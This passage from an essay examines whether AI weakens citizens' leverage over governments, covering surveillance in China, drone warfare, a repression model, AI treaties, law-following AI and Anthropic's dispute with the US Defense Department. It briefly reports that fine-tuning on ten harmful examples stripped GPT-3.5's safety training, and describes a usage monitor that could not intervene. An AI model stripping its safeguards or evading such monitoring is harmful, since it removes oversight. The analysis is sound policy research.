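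In Australia, automation removed a check that staff had provided. From 2016, the welfare agency used software to estimate past incomes and demand repayments from more than 400,000 people, mostly without an employee checking the calculations. Many owed nothing. Some employees objected, but the agency no longer needed them to send the letters. After recipients sued, the government conceded in 2019 that its method was unlawful, and it later repaid the money. In the inequality M + A + E + I ≥ G, automation had lowered A, the loss a government faces when agents refuse orders, while the courts maintained E.

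These examples involve simple rules and huge numbers of similar cases. Inspecting a mine, running a school or settling a land dispute still takes people, and those people can deliberately do the work badly.

### Using force

Drones have changed war faster than they have changed policing. By most estimates, they now cause the majority of casualties in Ukraine. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that software that steers a drone on its final approach raised the success rate of strikes from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only ground robots and drones. People still steered the machines remotely, repaired them and loaded them with explosives.

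Governments have begun to use drones against people at home too. In March 2025, after Haiti's police had lost most of the capital to armed gangs, the government started attacking the gangs with explosive drones, with help from a private American contractor. The drones killed hundreds of people within a year, including some children. A government with few reliable police officers could therefore still kill on a large scale.

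Governing a population takes many more people than killing it does, because somebody has to search houses, drive vans, guard cells and staff checkpoints. Iran had installed AI-driven cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but the cameras did not stop millions of people from joining an uprising in January 2026. The government still needed thousands of people who were willing to shoot. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how it survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, with a death toll that may have exceeded 30,000.

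Automation can weaken soldiers' leverage long before it replaces them all. Suppose a government has 1,000 soldiers. If it needs nearly all of them to clear a square, the operation may fail if 200 refuse. If it needs only 20 drone operators, it can choose the 20 most loyal soldiers, pay them generously and station them where they never see the crowd.

### Watching people

Towards the end, the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants to watch 16 million people, or about one watcher for every 60 inhabitants. Page (2026) points out in *AI and democracy* that AI could give a government one watcher for every citizen at a fraction of the cost. The AI could read messages, listen to conversations and look for early signs of disloyalty.

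Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) reports that Geedge Networks, a Chinese firm, is developing AI that uses people's internet activity, location and phone records to estimate their "political risk" before they have done anything in public.

There is also some evidence that surveillance technology already saves labour. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied purchases of facial recognition by Chinese police. A year after a department bought the technology, it was hiring significantly fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs instead of patrols. Desk officers still had to decide how to act on the software's matches.

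### When technology makes both protest and repression cheaper

Phones help protesters find one another and help the police find protesters, so it isn't obvious which side gains. Dragu and Lupu (2020) built a mathematical model to work this out in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*. The model covers only preventive repression, not what a government does once crowds have filled the streets.

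A government chooses an amount of preventive repression, r, and an opposition group chooses how much effort to put into organising, p. Neither sees the other's choice in advance. The government stops the group at the start with probability S(r). If it fails to, the group brings it down with probability G(p). The chance that the government falls is therefore

[1 − S(r)] × G(p)

The government gets a payoff of 1 if it survives and 0 if it falls, and the opposition gets the reverse. Each side also loses some payoff for the effort it makes. Dragu and Lupu assume that more effort always helps, but that each extra unit helps no more than the one before. They also assume that better technology, t, reduces the payoff each side loses for an extra unit of effort.

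The outcome depends on how the government and the opposition each react to what they expect the other to do. A government represses more when it expects more organising, because repression is worthwhile only if a dangerous movement would otherwise appear. Expecting more repression makes the opposition organise less, since organising isn't worthwhile if the police stop it first.

Better technology therefore gives the government two reasons to repress more, since its own tools are cheaper and the opposition is more dangerous now that its tools are cheaper too. The effect on how much the opposition organises is mixed, because organising is easier but the police are more likely to stop it.

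In the simplest version, S(r) = r, G(p) = p, and the costs are r²/2t and p²/2t. Each small additional unit of repression gains the government p and costs it r/t, so the government stops at r = tp. By the same reasoning, the opposition stops at p = t(1 − r). Solving the two equations gives r = t²/(1 + t²) and p = t/(1 + t²), which produce these figures.

| Technology, t | Chance that repression stops the group | Opposition's effort, p | Chance that the government falls |
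|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 0.24 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.40 | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 0.40 | 8% |
| 3 | 90% | 0.30 | 3% |

When the level of technology, t, is low, better technology makes the government more likely to fall, as many people hoped social media would during the Arab uprisings of 2011. Above a t of about 0.58, it makes the government safer. That turning point depends on the particular formulas, but repression and its success rate rise with t throughout the table, and Dragu and Lupu prove that this also holds under their general assumptions.

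The proof also covers technology that helps only the opposition. An encrypted messaging app may be useless to the police, but they will expect the opposition to organise more and will work harder to stop it. The government is still worse off than before, because the opposition puts more effort into bringing it down. The government would therefore ban such an app if it could.

Mass killings mostly happen after people have taken to the streets, so fewer people may die in a country whose government prevents demonstrations. Dragu and Lupu write in *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* that no protest movement in Egypt since 2011 has resembled the one that brought down Hosni Mubarak, and that surveillance may be part of the reason. Some of the fall in physical abuse that Fariss found in his corrected scores could therefore come from better prevention rather than greater respect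 for rights.

Dragu and Lupu suggest that their model also applies to rights commitments, because legal limits make repression harder, whereas technology makes it easier. A government that faced such limits would repress less and its people would protest more, which is roughly what Conrad and Ritter found for treaties in dictatorships. But a law makes repression harder only if somebody enforces it against the government, and AI may reduce the number of people who can.

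Several of the model's assumptions favour the government. Repression never makes anyone angrier, since the opposition gets a payoff of 1 from toppling the government whether it was harsh or mild. The police also never arrest the wrong person. If they often did, and the victims' friends joined the opposition as a result, more repression could lead to more organising and the results might not hold.

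### Evidence from Chinese cities and counties

Beraja and colleagues found that local security agencies in China bought significantly more facial recognition in the three months after an outbreak of unrest. Because police buy more of it where they expect trouble, a simple comparison of places with and without it would be misleading.

They used the weather to get around the problem, because it affects how likely people are to protest, especially when protests are going on elsewhere in the country, and the police cannot control it. Weather that favoured protest produced less unrest in places whose police had already bought a lot of facial recognition. Where past purchases were one standard deviation (a common measure of how much places differ) higher, the effect of such weather was about a quarter smaller. Where police had bought both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, it was about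 half as large. Cameras alone did not reduce the effect, and neither did AI that hospitals, schools and banks had bought.

This is good evidence for this subject, although the purchases were not random and the estimate of a quarter is fairly imprecise. The data end before the recent jump in AI's abilities. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think AI is yet the main source of China's political stability.

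*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) examines how surveillance affects public spending. A dictator usually can't tell committed opponents from people who merely grumble, because both hide their opinions. In a hypothetical county with 1,000 discontented people, ten would organise a protest. If the police don't know which ten, building a clinic may be the cheapest way to keep the other 990 from joining them. If the police can identify the ten, arresting them costs less than the clinic.

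China's Golden Shield Project allowed a test because it reached different places at different times. Its first phase, which ended in 2005, linked population records, identity checks and internet monitoring. If a blacklisted person booked a train to Beijing, for example, the system alerted local police, who could stop them from leaving. A later phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts.

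Counties in places that had finished the first phase later spent between 4 and 12 percent more on public security than Xu estimates they would have otherwise, depending on the method. After installing cameras, each pilot county arrested about 0.1 more political activists a year. The average was 0.13, so arrests nearly doubled. Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly where there was more surveillance, and most other measures of public services, including hospital beds, also lagged.

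The findings on public spending concern neglect as well as abuse. They suggest that a government may spend less on people simply because it has less to fear from them, even while it still needs their work. However, Xu identified the places that finished the first phase partly from ministry awards for excellent work, and prefectures with unusually keen police may have differed in other ways. The gap in arrests had also closed by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or that people may have learned to hide, but could not tell which from the data.

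### What researchers have found since

The newest evidence from China suggests that surveillance can strengthen a government by making its own employees more obedient. Chinese cities employ grid workers, who each watch a small area, visit households and settle quarrels. Many used to skip patrols or make up their reports. They now carry phones that track their movements, and must upload live photographs to prove that they are on patrol. The sociologist Han Zhang examined 51,611 government contracts and found fewer protests in cities that monitored their grid workers this way (Population Studies and Training Center, *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance*, 2026).

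Machines have not replaced the grid workers, and the government still needs them. But a worker who can no longer skip a patrol without being caught has lost much of the power to resist quietly, so A can fall while the number of agents stays the same.

Surveillance also seems to work less well as people get used to it. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) argues that people in China follow everyday rules more closely when they know the state is monitoring them, but that the effect weakens as they learn what they can get away with. Recorded protests in China have also kept rising. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) takes this as a sign that technology has given the government less control than many people feared, since workers with unpaid wages and families who have lost their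 land still have the same grievances.

The rise in protests suggests that surveillance does not suppress all dissent. Most Chinese protests involve a few dozen or a few hundred people with a complaint against a local official. Surveillance might do little to stop these protests but still prevent them from merging into a national movement. Even that can fail, as the 2022 protests against pandemic lockdowns spread across many cities.

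The technology has spread well beyond China. In *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, Carter and Carter studied 153 projects that Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, carried out in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. In autocracies, the projects led to more digital surveillance, more internet shutdowns and filtering, and more arrests and other punishment for what people wrote online. They had no such effect in democracies. Carter and Carter think voters, courts, journalists and privacy laws explain the difference.

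That is encouraging for established democracies. It also means that a democracy that buys the equipment for traffic control may still have it after its courts and newspapers have weakened. Carrozza and colleagues worry most about such countries. Few other governments have the decades of neighbourhood committees and local police on which China built its system, but they can now buy the main components ready-made.

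### The problem of false alarms

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that no government will ever be able to predict reliably who will rebel. Real opponents are rare, so even an accurate program will mostly flag innocent people.

Suppose a city has a million people, ten of whom are planning to bring down the government, and a program classifies 99 percent of people correctly. It will probably flag all ten, but it will also flag 1 percent of everyone else, or about 10,000 people, so only about one in a thousand suspects is a real plotter. For even half the suspects to be real plotters, the program could wrongly flag only one innocent person in 100,000.

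The police can demand stronger evidence before they flag anyone, but then they will miss some real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian think governments swing between flagging innocent people and missing opponents. During the pandemic, phones in China displayed a health code, and a red code kept people at home. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. Anger at arbitrary restrictions built up until people demonstrated in several cities that November, and the government dropped most of the rules within weeks.

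They give two further reasons why better software won't solve the problem. Once people know what the police are looking for, they use code words or leave their phones at home. Officials also feed the system false figures because their careers depend on looking successful.

Anastasopoulos and Lian's claim that "No amount of processing power can change this arithmetic" seems too strong. The arithmetic is right only for a single check. If a second program with the same accuracy examined the 10,000 suspects and made its mistakes independently, it would clear about 9,900 of them, and a third would leave one or two. In practice, the mistakes would overlap, because a journalist who talks to dissidents will look suspicious to every program. Still, each round of checks once required detectives, and AI agents that can read a suspect's entire correspondence may do it cheaply. Zhang's findings also suggest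 that a government can catch some of the officials who falsify their reports.

A ruler may also be content with a crude system. Imprisoning someone by mistake takes substantial resources, but stopping 10,000 people from boarding trains for a week takes very few. Since 9,990 of those people had done nothing, inaccurate surveillance may be worse for a government's people than accurate surveillance would be, even if it is also a weakness for the government.

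### How quickly governments can use it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform society because organisations change slowly, even when inventions arrive quickly. Factories needed about forty years to get much benefit from electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked to suit the motors.

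Government offices may be slower than factories to put AI to use. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department that tested fraud-detection software. The software correctly identified companies that existed only on paper, which inspectors confirmed by visiting. But the department was slow and inconsistent in acting on the warnings because it had no procedure for following them up. Several governments have had similar difficulty using imported surveillance equipment, according to research by Steven Feldstein that Carter and Carter cite.

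This delay is probably the best reason to doubt that governments will stop needing their people soon, and the modest American employment figures support it. It is less reassuring about repression, because a government can tolerate a badly organised tax office for years, but rulers who fear for their survival are likely to give the police whatever they need. Chinese cities were buying facial recognition within three months of unrest. Bullock and colleagues also do not expect the delay to last, since they think people tend to overestimate a technology's early effects and underestimate its later ones.

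### What AI gives to citizens

AI can also make citizens stronger. Page argues that it spreads expert knowledge cheaply, so people could have an AI agent check a politician's claims against the evidence and against what the politician said last year. In an experiment he describes, with about 3,000 participants, people who used AI to research political questions became better at telling true claims from false ones. The gain was useful but modest, about as large as from an ordinary internet search.

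AI may help most with monitoring officials, which takes a lot of tedious work. In 2016 a group of Brazilian activists began using software called Rosie to check the expenses of members of parliament. It picked out suspicious claims and published them for anyone to examine. A small organisation can now do much more than this, and the effect on A and M could be real, because hiding a bribe or a secret prison means hiding many records.

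*The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman, 2026) describes a similar gain for referendums that citizens start themselves. AI can draft the law, find likely supporters and organise collecting signatures, work that used to take activists years. But it can do the same for a wealthy group that hides behind thousands of invented citizens. Days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fabricated recording circulated in which a liberal candidate seemed to discuss how to rig the vote.

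Page acknowledges that his hopeful case depends on people having AI that serves them. The same AI would be a means of influence if a few companies could slant its answers, or of surveillance if a government could read what people asked it. Competition between companies might prevent the slanting, but it would do less to prevent surveillance in a country where every company must obey the police.

The case is also much stronger where votes count. AI does not take away anyone's vote, so a government that faces honest elections still needs people's support, and better-informed voters are harder to fool. Under a dictatorship, knowing more about the ruler's crimes gives people a stronger motive to act but no new means to do it. AI that helps them organise is like the encrypted app in Dragu and Lupu's model, where the app leads the police to repress more.

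### Who would still be needed

A highly automated government would still need some people, and would probably come to depend on fewer of them before it depended on none. A handful of firms dominate the production of advanced chips, Nvidia above all, and a small number of companies control the most capable models, as Anastasopoulos and Lian point out. Engineers also remain necessary. Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

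Each member of such a group would have far more leverage than an ordinary taxpayer. If a thousand shopkeepers stopped paying tax, the government would lose little revenue, but a thousand engineers might be able to shut down the police's computers. The engineers would not necessarily do so on the shopkeepers' behalf. Selectorate theory suggests that a ruler would buy the engineers' support with private rewards, and could give them good courts for their contracts and good schools for their children without extending either to anyone else.

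The group might even take power for itself. The sultans of medieval Egypt relied on the Mamluks, slave soldiers bought abroad who had no ties to the local population. In 1250 the Mamluks killed the sultan and began to rule the country, and ordinary Egyptians had no more say than before.

Some engineers would refuse to help with repression because they think it is wrong. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let its contract lapse, but the Pentagon continued the project with other companies. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department declared the company a risk to its supply chain. OpenAI, which said its own terms contained similar limits, reached an agreement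 with the department almost at once.

In both cases the refusal caused the government some delay and embarrassment but did not leave it without a supplier. A refusal would constrain a government only if every capable company joined in, and each company can win a contract by not joining. The engineers were also citizens of a democracy who could speak to journalists and find other jobs. Engineers in a dictatorship would find both harder, and the ruler could monitor their work at least as closely as Chinese cities monitor their grid workers.

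Most governments would have to get their chips and models from abroad, so foreign companies and the governments that regulate them would hold this kind of leverage, which is part of E in the inequality. The United States used it in 2019, when it restricted sales of American technology to Hikvision, SenseTime and other Chinese surveillance companies because of the repression of the Uyghurs. The companies survived, and the surveillance in Xinjiang continued. A supplier may also have no interest in rights, as Georgians have found with Papillon's facial recognition.

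Suppliers also lose some of their influence over a government once they have delivered. Chips keep working for years, and nobody can take back a copy of an openly published model, such as those from DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies, once a police force has downloaded it. A government that only wants to watch its own people may manage with what it has, though one that wants to keep up with rival armies will still need the newest chips and the best engineers.

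## Whether protections can be secured before the need disappears

Governments still need their people for most things, so people still have leverage. They could use it now to win protections that outlast it, much as British workers won the vote instead of a few years of better treatment. But a ruler has little reason to keep a promise once the threat behind it has gone. Each proposal therefore has to be tested by asking who would enforce it once popular leverage has fallen, and why they would.

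### New treaties and laws on AI

The Council of Europe, a 46-member organisation separate from the European Union, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* requires governments to keep their own use of AI consistent with human rights and democratic processes. They must assess the risks of AI systems, document systems that could significantly affect people's rights, give people a way to complain, and set up independent oversight. Each government can apply the same rules to companies that don't act on a government's behalf, or take other suitable measures.

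A government need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though those activities must still respect its existing human rights obligations. National defence falls outside the convention. Governments often describe the surveillance of protesters as a national security matter, so the exemption could cover much of what threatens people's ability to organise.

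The United States, the European Union, Britain and Georgia signed the convention on the first day. Georgia's government was soon using facial recognition against the protesters in Tbilisi. Canada, Japan and Switzerland signed in early 2025. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it, but none had done so by the middle of 2025.

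Parties to the convention will report to one another and settle disagreements by negotiation. The convention has no court or complaints committee of its own, so it lacks enforcement, the only design feature that seemed to improve results in the review of 224 treaty studies. Its general promises mostly restate older ones. The duty to document AI systems could make abuse a little riskier, because a victim who can prove how the police used a system can take that evidence to an existing court.

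The European Court of Human Rights has already ruled on facial recognition. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The police apparently used facial recognition to find him, and a Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European court held that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression under the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, which contains nothing about AI. Russia had left the system by then, but Georgians can still bring similar cases. The other member governments supervise compliance with the court's rulings, and their last resort is to expel a country, which deters only a government that wants to stay.

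The European Union's AI Act has stronger penalties. Since February 2025 it has banned some uses of AI, such as using profiling alone to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for certain purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing a terrorist attack, and they normally need permission from a judge or an independent authority. A company that breaks the bans can be fined up to 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, but each member country decides whether and how much to fine its own public authorities. The Act also exempts AI that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

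One of the Act's rules would keep people involved in using force. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm the match before anybody acts on it. This preserves some of A, the loss from agents refusing orders, because either person can refuse to confirm the match. But EU or national law can waive the rule for police and border guards. In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, which include this one, by up to 16 months.

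In March 2025 Hungary's parliament let the police use facial recognition to identify people at banned Pride marches and fine them. Lawyers argued that this would break the AI Act. More than 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June, and the police then announced that they would not take action against the participants. The size of the crowd seems to have protected them, so the episode is little evidence that the Act would protect people without a crowd.

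The EU can also penalize a government when no one is protesting. In June 2024 its Court of Justice fined Hungary €200 million for breaking asylum rules, plus €1 million for each further day of noncompliance. The Commission deducted the money from Hungary's EU funds. The government kept its policy, so it could evidently bear losing €365 million a year, but it was still losing money over its treatment of people who had no vote there. Other member states have a reason to insist on such fines whether or not Hungarians have any leverage, because common rules are worth less to every member if each government can ignore the ones it dislikes. However, the penalty depends on Hungary wanting EU money, and most of the world's governments receive none.

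### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Some researchers want AI agents to be able to refuse orders, so that rulers who replace people with them still face a check on their power. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes that developers design AI agents to refuse to break the law, even when their users order them to. It contrasts these with "AI henchmen", which would break the law out of loyalty to their users. A human henchman may have a conscience or fear prison, but an AI agent might have no equivalent of either. Courts could punish the user instead, but that is a weak deterrent when the user runs the government. The paper therefore argues that the law should impose duties on AI agents directly, without giving them rights. It argues that the case for requiring law-following agents is especially strong where they would exercise government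 power.

Anthropic gives a similar reason in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. It writes that illegitimate seizures of power have "historically needed many human hands to help", including those of soldiers and officials. Anthropic worries that replacing these people with AI would remove a check, and it wants Claude's refusals to serve the same purpose. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells Claude to refuse to help with such seizures even if Anthropic asks.

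The comparison between soldiers and AI models is imperfect because soldiers decide separately. If a regiment of 1,000 is ordered to shoot, some soldiers will and some won't, and the commander cannot be sure how many. A thousand copies of one AI model will probably all respond in much the same way. If the model refuses, the ruler cannot rely on a few copies to obey, but if somebody has removed the refusal, no copies will be left to resist.

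Law-following AI also protects people only as well as the law does. In December 2024 Georgia's parliament banned masks at demonstrations, which makes protesters easier to identify. A system that followed Georgian law would help the police find people who had covered their faces. A ruler who controls parliament and the courts can make most orders lawful before giving them. Because this takes time and happens partly in public, law-following AI would probably be more useful against a sudden coup than against years of gradual repression. Somebody also has to decide whose interpretation of the law the system accepts when lawyers disagree.

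Claude's constitution is meant to address this by going beyond the law. Under it, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, and whether courts, elections and a free press can still hold that person to account. These tests offer more protection against a captured parliament than the law alone. They also mean that a company's document and an AI system's judgement help to decide which governments are legitimate, and many people who dislike their government would still object to that.

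The power to retrain the system matters even more than the power to define the law. Suppose a ruler would lose 3 if a system refused an order. If the ruler would lose only 0.2 by having engineers remove the refusal, they will remove it, and the refusal adds only 0.2 to A. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues got past the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. That model is now old, and a developer can refuse to offer such training on its own servers, but it can't stop a police force from retraining a copy the force has downloaded.

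Developers can remove refusals too, sometimes for good reasons. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic worked promptly with the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. Claude's constitution also asks Claude not to undermine Anthropic's ability to correct it, because an AI that nobody could correct would be dangerous if its values were wrong. A government that wants a refusal removed may therefore only need to persuade or compel the company.

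### Whether a supplier can hold a government to limits

The US Defense Department put this kind of pressure on Anthropic in their 2026 dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to replace the restrictions in its terms of use with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

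Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The department's clause would only have restated the law, while Anthropic's two limits went further and so could have constrained the department even where Congress had not.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the terms, however. The court found that the company could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and could not alter or shut down a model after delivery. The version for national security users included a monitor that scored requests for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not intervene. If officials had broken the terms in secret, the company would probably never have known.

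On 24 February the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that he had "many other vendors to choose from". He gave it three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a risk to the department's supply chain, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic estimated that these measures could cut its revenue for the year by billions of dollars.

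A supplier can hold a government to a limit only if changing suppliers would be harder for the government than accepting the limit. Changing suppliers was clearly somewhat difficult in this case. The department allowed itself six months to stop using Claude. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, the department's negotiator wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. By April other agencies were reportedly deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Anthropic had enough leverage from the quality of its models to keep the government negotiating, but not enough to make it accept the two limits.

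Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because the department had used two different statutes. In the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The court found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would sabotage its model, but Lin also wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier. Her ruling makes it harder for the government to punish a company that refuses, but does not make it harder to surveil Americans.

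The other case went against Anthropic. In April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against interference with the military's supply of AI during an active conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

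Katsas's reasoning could affect law-following AI as well as contracts. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions, together with the contract dispute, could make it unreliable in military operations. If this reasoning stands, a developer gives the government a legal reason to exclude it by openly designing its models to refuse certain orders. Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that the statute does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

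Anthropic's position faces a democratic objection. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military decisions. According to the department, Anthropic had proposed that officials call it for permission whenever they needed an exception to a limit. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier of essential AI should not keep control over lawful military uses. The objection is strong while voters and Congress can set the limits themselves, but much weaker if they have lost that ability. By then, however, the government could also more easily replace or coerce the company.

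On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In November, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The case was still open that month.

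Anthropic also had help from employees of OpenAI and Google, who filed a brief supporting it in their personal capacities. A company in a dictatorship could hardly expect such help.

### Keeping people useful

Drago and Laine would rather preserve people's leverage than find a substitute for it. Their plan has three parts, which they call avert, diffuse and democratize.

Averting means making the world harder to harm with AI, so that governments have less reason to centralise control of the technology. Nobody has to enforce these defences afterwards. Once engineers have fixed the software in power stations, it stays fixed whether or not the government keeps its promises. But better defences remove only one motive for concentrating power, and a ruler may have others.

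To diffuse means to put AI in ordinary people's hands. At first, developers would build AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. Later, each person would have some control over the AI economy and an AI that serves them. This would maintain popular pressure, M, because strikes hurt an economy that still depends on people's work.

Drago and Laine's own account of how companies behave makes this difficult. They imagine an AI system in 2030 that does a junior employee's work better for $10,000 a year, a saving of at least 80 percent. Keeping people involved would slow the system down and make its results worse, so a company that kept its staff would lose to competitors that didn't. If that is right, AI that helps workers will preserve their jobs only while a person with AI does better than AI alone.

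Chess went through a period when a human partner could still improve a computer's play. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also used computers. Programs later became so strong that a human partner added little. The period may last much longer in nursing or plumbing, and laws could extend it by requiring human staff. But people would then depend on the government to keep enforcing those laws against companies that wanted to save money, and not to exempt itself.

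Democratizing means tying institutions more closely to people's needs before AI weakens the incentive to meet them. Norway and Botswana, which had working institutions before they gained great mineral wealth, are encouraging examples, but their voters could still remove the government. Stronger elections and courts would make it harder to take power away from people, but not permanently, because officials and soldiers would still have to side with the voters in a crisis.

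Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first and to dismiss senior staff later. The employees who could still threaten an effective strike may therefore feel safe for several years, and by the time they feel threatened, a strike may no longer have much effect.

### Shares in the AI economy

If people can no longer earn much by working, they could own part of what replaces them. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that large American companies pay an annual tax, in their own shares, worth 2.5 percent of their market value. A public fund would distribute money and shares to every adult citizen.

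The stakes would build up slowly. If each year's payment came to 2.5 percent of a company's shares and nobody sold any, after n years citizens would own

1 − 0.975ⁿ

of the company. That is 22 percent after ten years and 40 percent after twenty. They would have a majority only after 28 years, so a programme that started once people had lost their jobs would come far too late to give them control.

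Many people given shares would also sell them. In 1992 Russia began giving every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply or put them into funds that collapsed, and a small number of buyers ended up with much of the country's industry. A rule against selling would prevent this, but the government could later repeal it.

Giving people income also has a different effect from giving them control. Someone who receives a dividend has money but nothing to withhold, so the payment reduces neglect without adding to M. Voting shares could add to it. If millions of shareholders could dismiss the board of a company that ran the police's computers, they would have a power somewhat like the power to strike. They would keep it only if the government did not change company law.

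Alaska has tested how well a legal promise protects a dividend. Since 1976, its constitution has required the state to save part of its oil revenue in a permanent fund, and the state has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The constitution protects the fund's principal but doesn't mention the dividend. In 1999, 83 percent of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. But in 2016, after low oil prices had caused a budget deficit, Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend from about $2,050 to $1,022. The next year, the state supreme court ruled that the dividend depended on the legislature's yearly budget.

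Alaska's dividend survived because residents vote and tend to punish politicians who threaten it. Without that pressure, the constitutional clause would protect the fund but would not entitle anyone to a payment from it. A clause guaranteeing the payment would be stronger because a resident could sue for a definite sum, but a judge would still need officials to release the money.

Who owns the fund also matters. Andersen and Ross found signs that oil did little harm to democracy until governments collected most of the revenue. A government that held the nation's AI shares on its people's behalf would receive a large income that didn't depend on their work, which is the problem the shares were meant to solve. Giving shares directly to individuals avoids this. Their shares would be safer still if they were of the same class as those held by the wealthy and foreign investors a ruler still needed,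 because cancelling ordinary people's shares might frighten those investors. A careful ruler might still reassure them, though.

Companies could also make such promises. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) suggested that AI companies sign binding contracts to give away part of any profits that become enormous compared with the world economy. A company might agree early because it probably won't make that much. If it thinks it has a one in 1,000 chance of making $1 trillion and promises half, the promise costs it only about $500 million on average. A company that did make $1 trillion would have a $500 billion incentive to escape the contract, and a court would need a government willing to enforce it against what might be the country's most important company.

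### Taxing AI before governments stop needing taxpayers

In *Position* (2026), Irwin, Wu and Barez recommend more research on a token tax. AI models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and developers usually charge by the token. Under a 10 percent tax, an AI company that billed a customer $1 would pay 10 cents to the government of the country where the customer lives. Countries without AI companies would therefore get revenue too, and a company could not avoid the tax by moving its computers abroad.

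They take a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood to show why governments might need it. The most that taxes on work can raise, as a share of national income, is

(1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

where α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital and ε measures how much the taxable income from work shrinks as taxes rise. Suppose ε is 0.5. If owners receive 40 percent of income, the maximum is 0.6 ÷ 1.3, or about 46 percent. If AI raises their share to 90 percent, it falls to 0.1 ÷ 1.05, or less than 10 percent.

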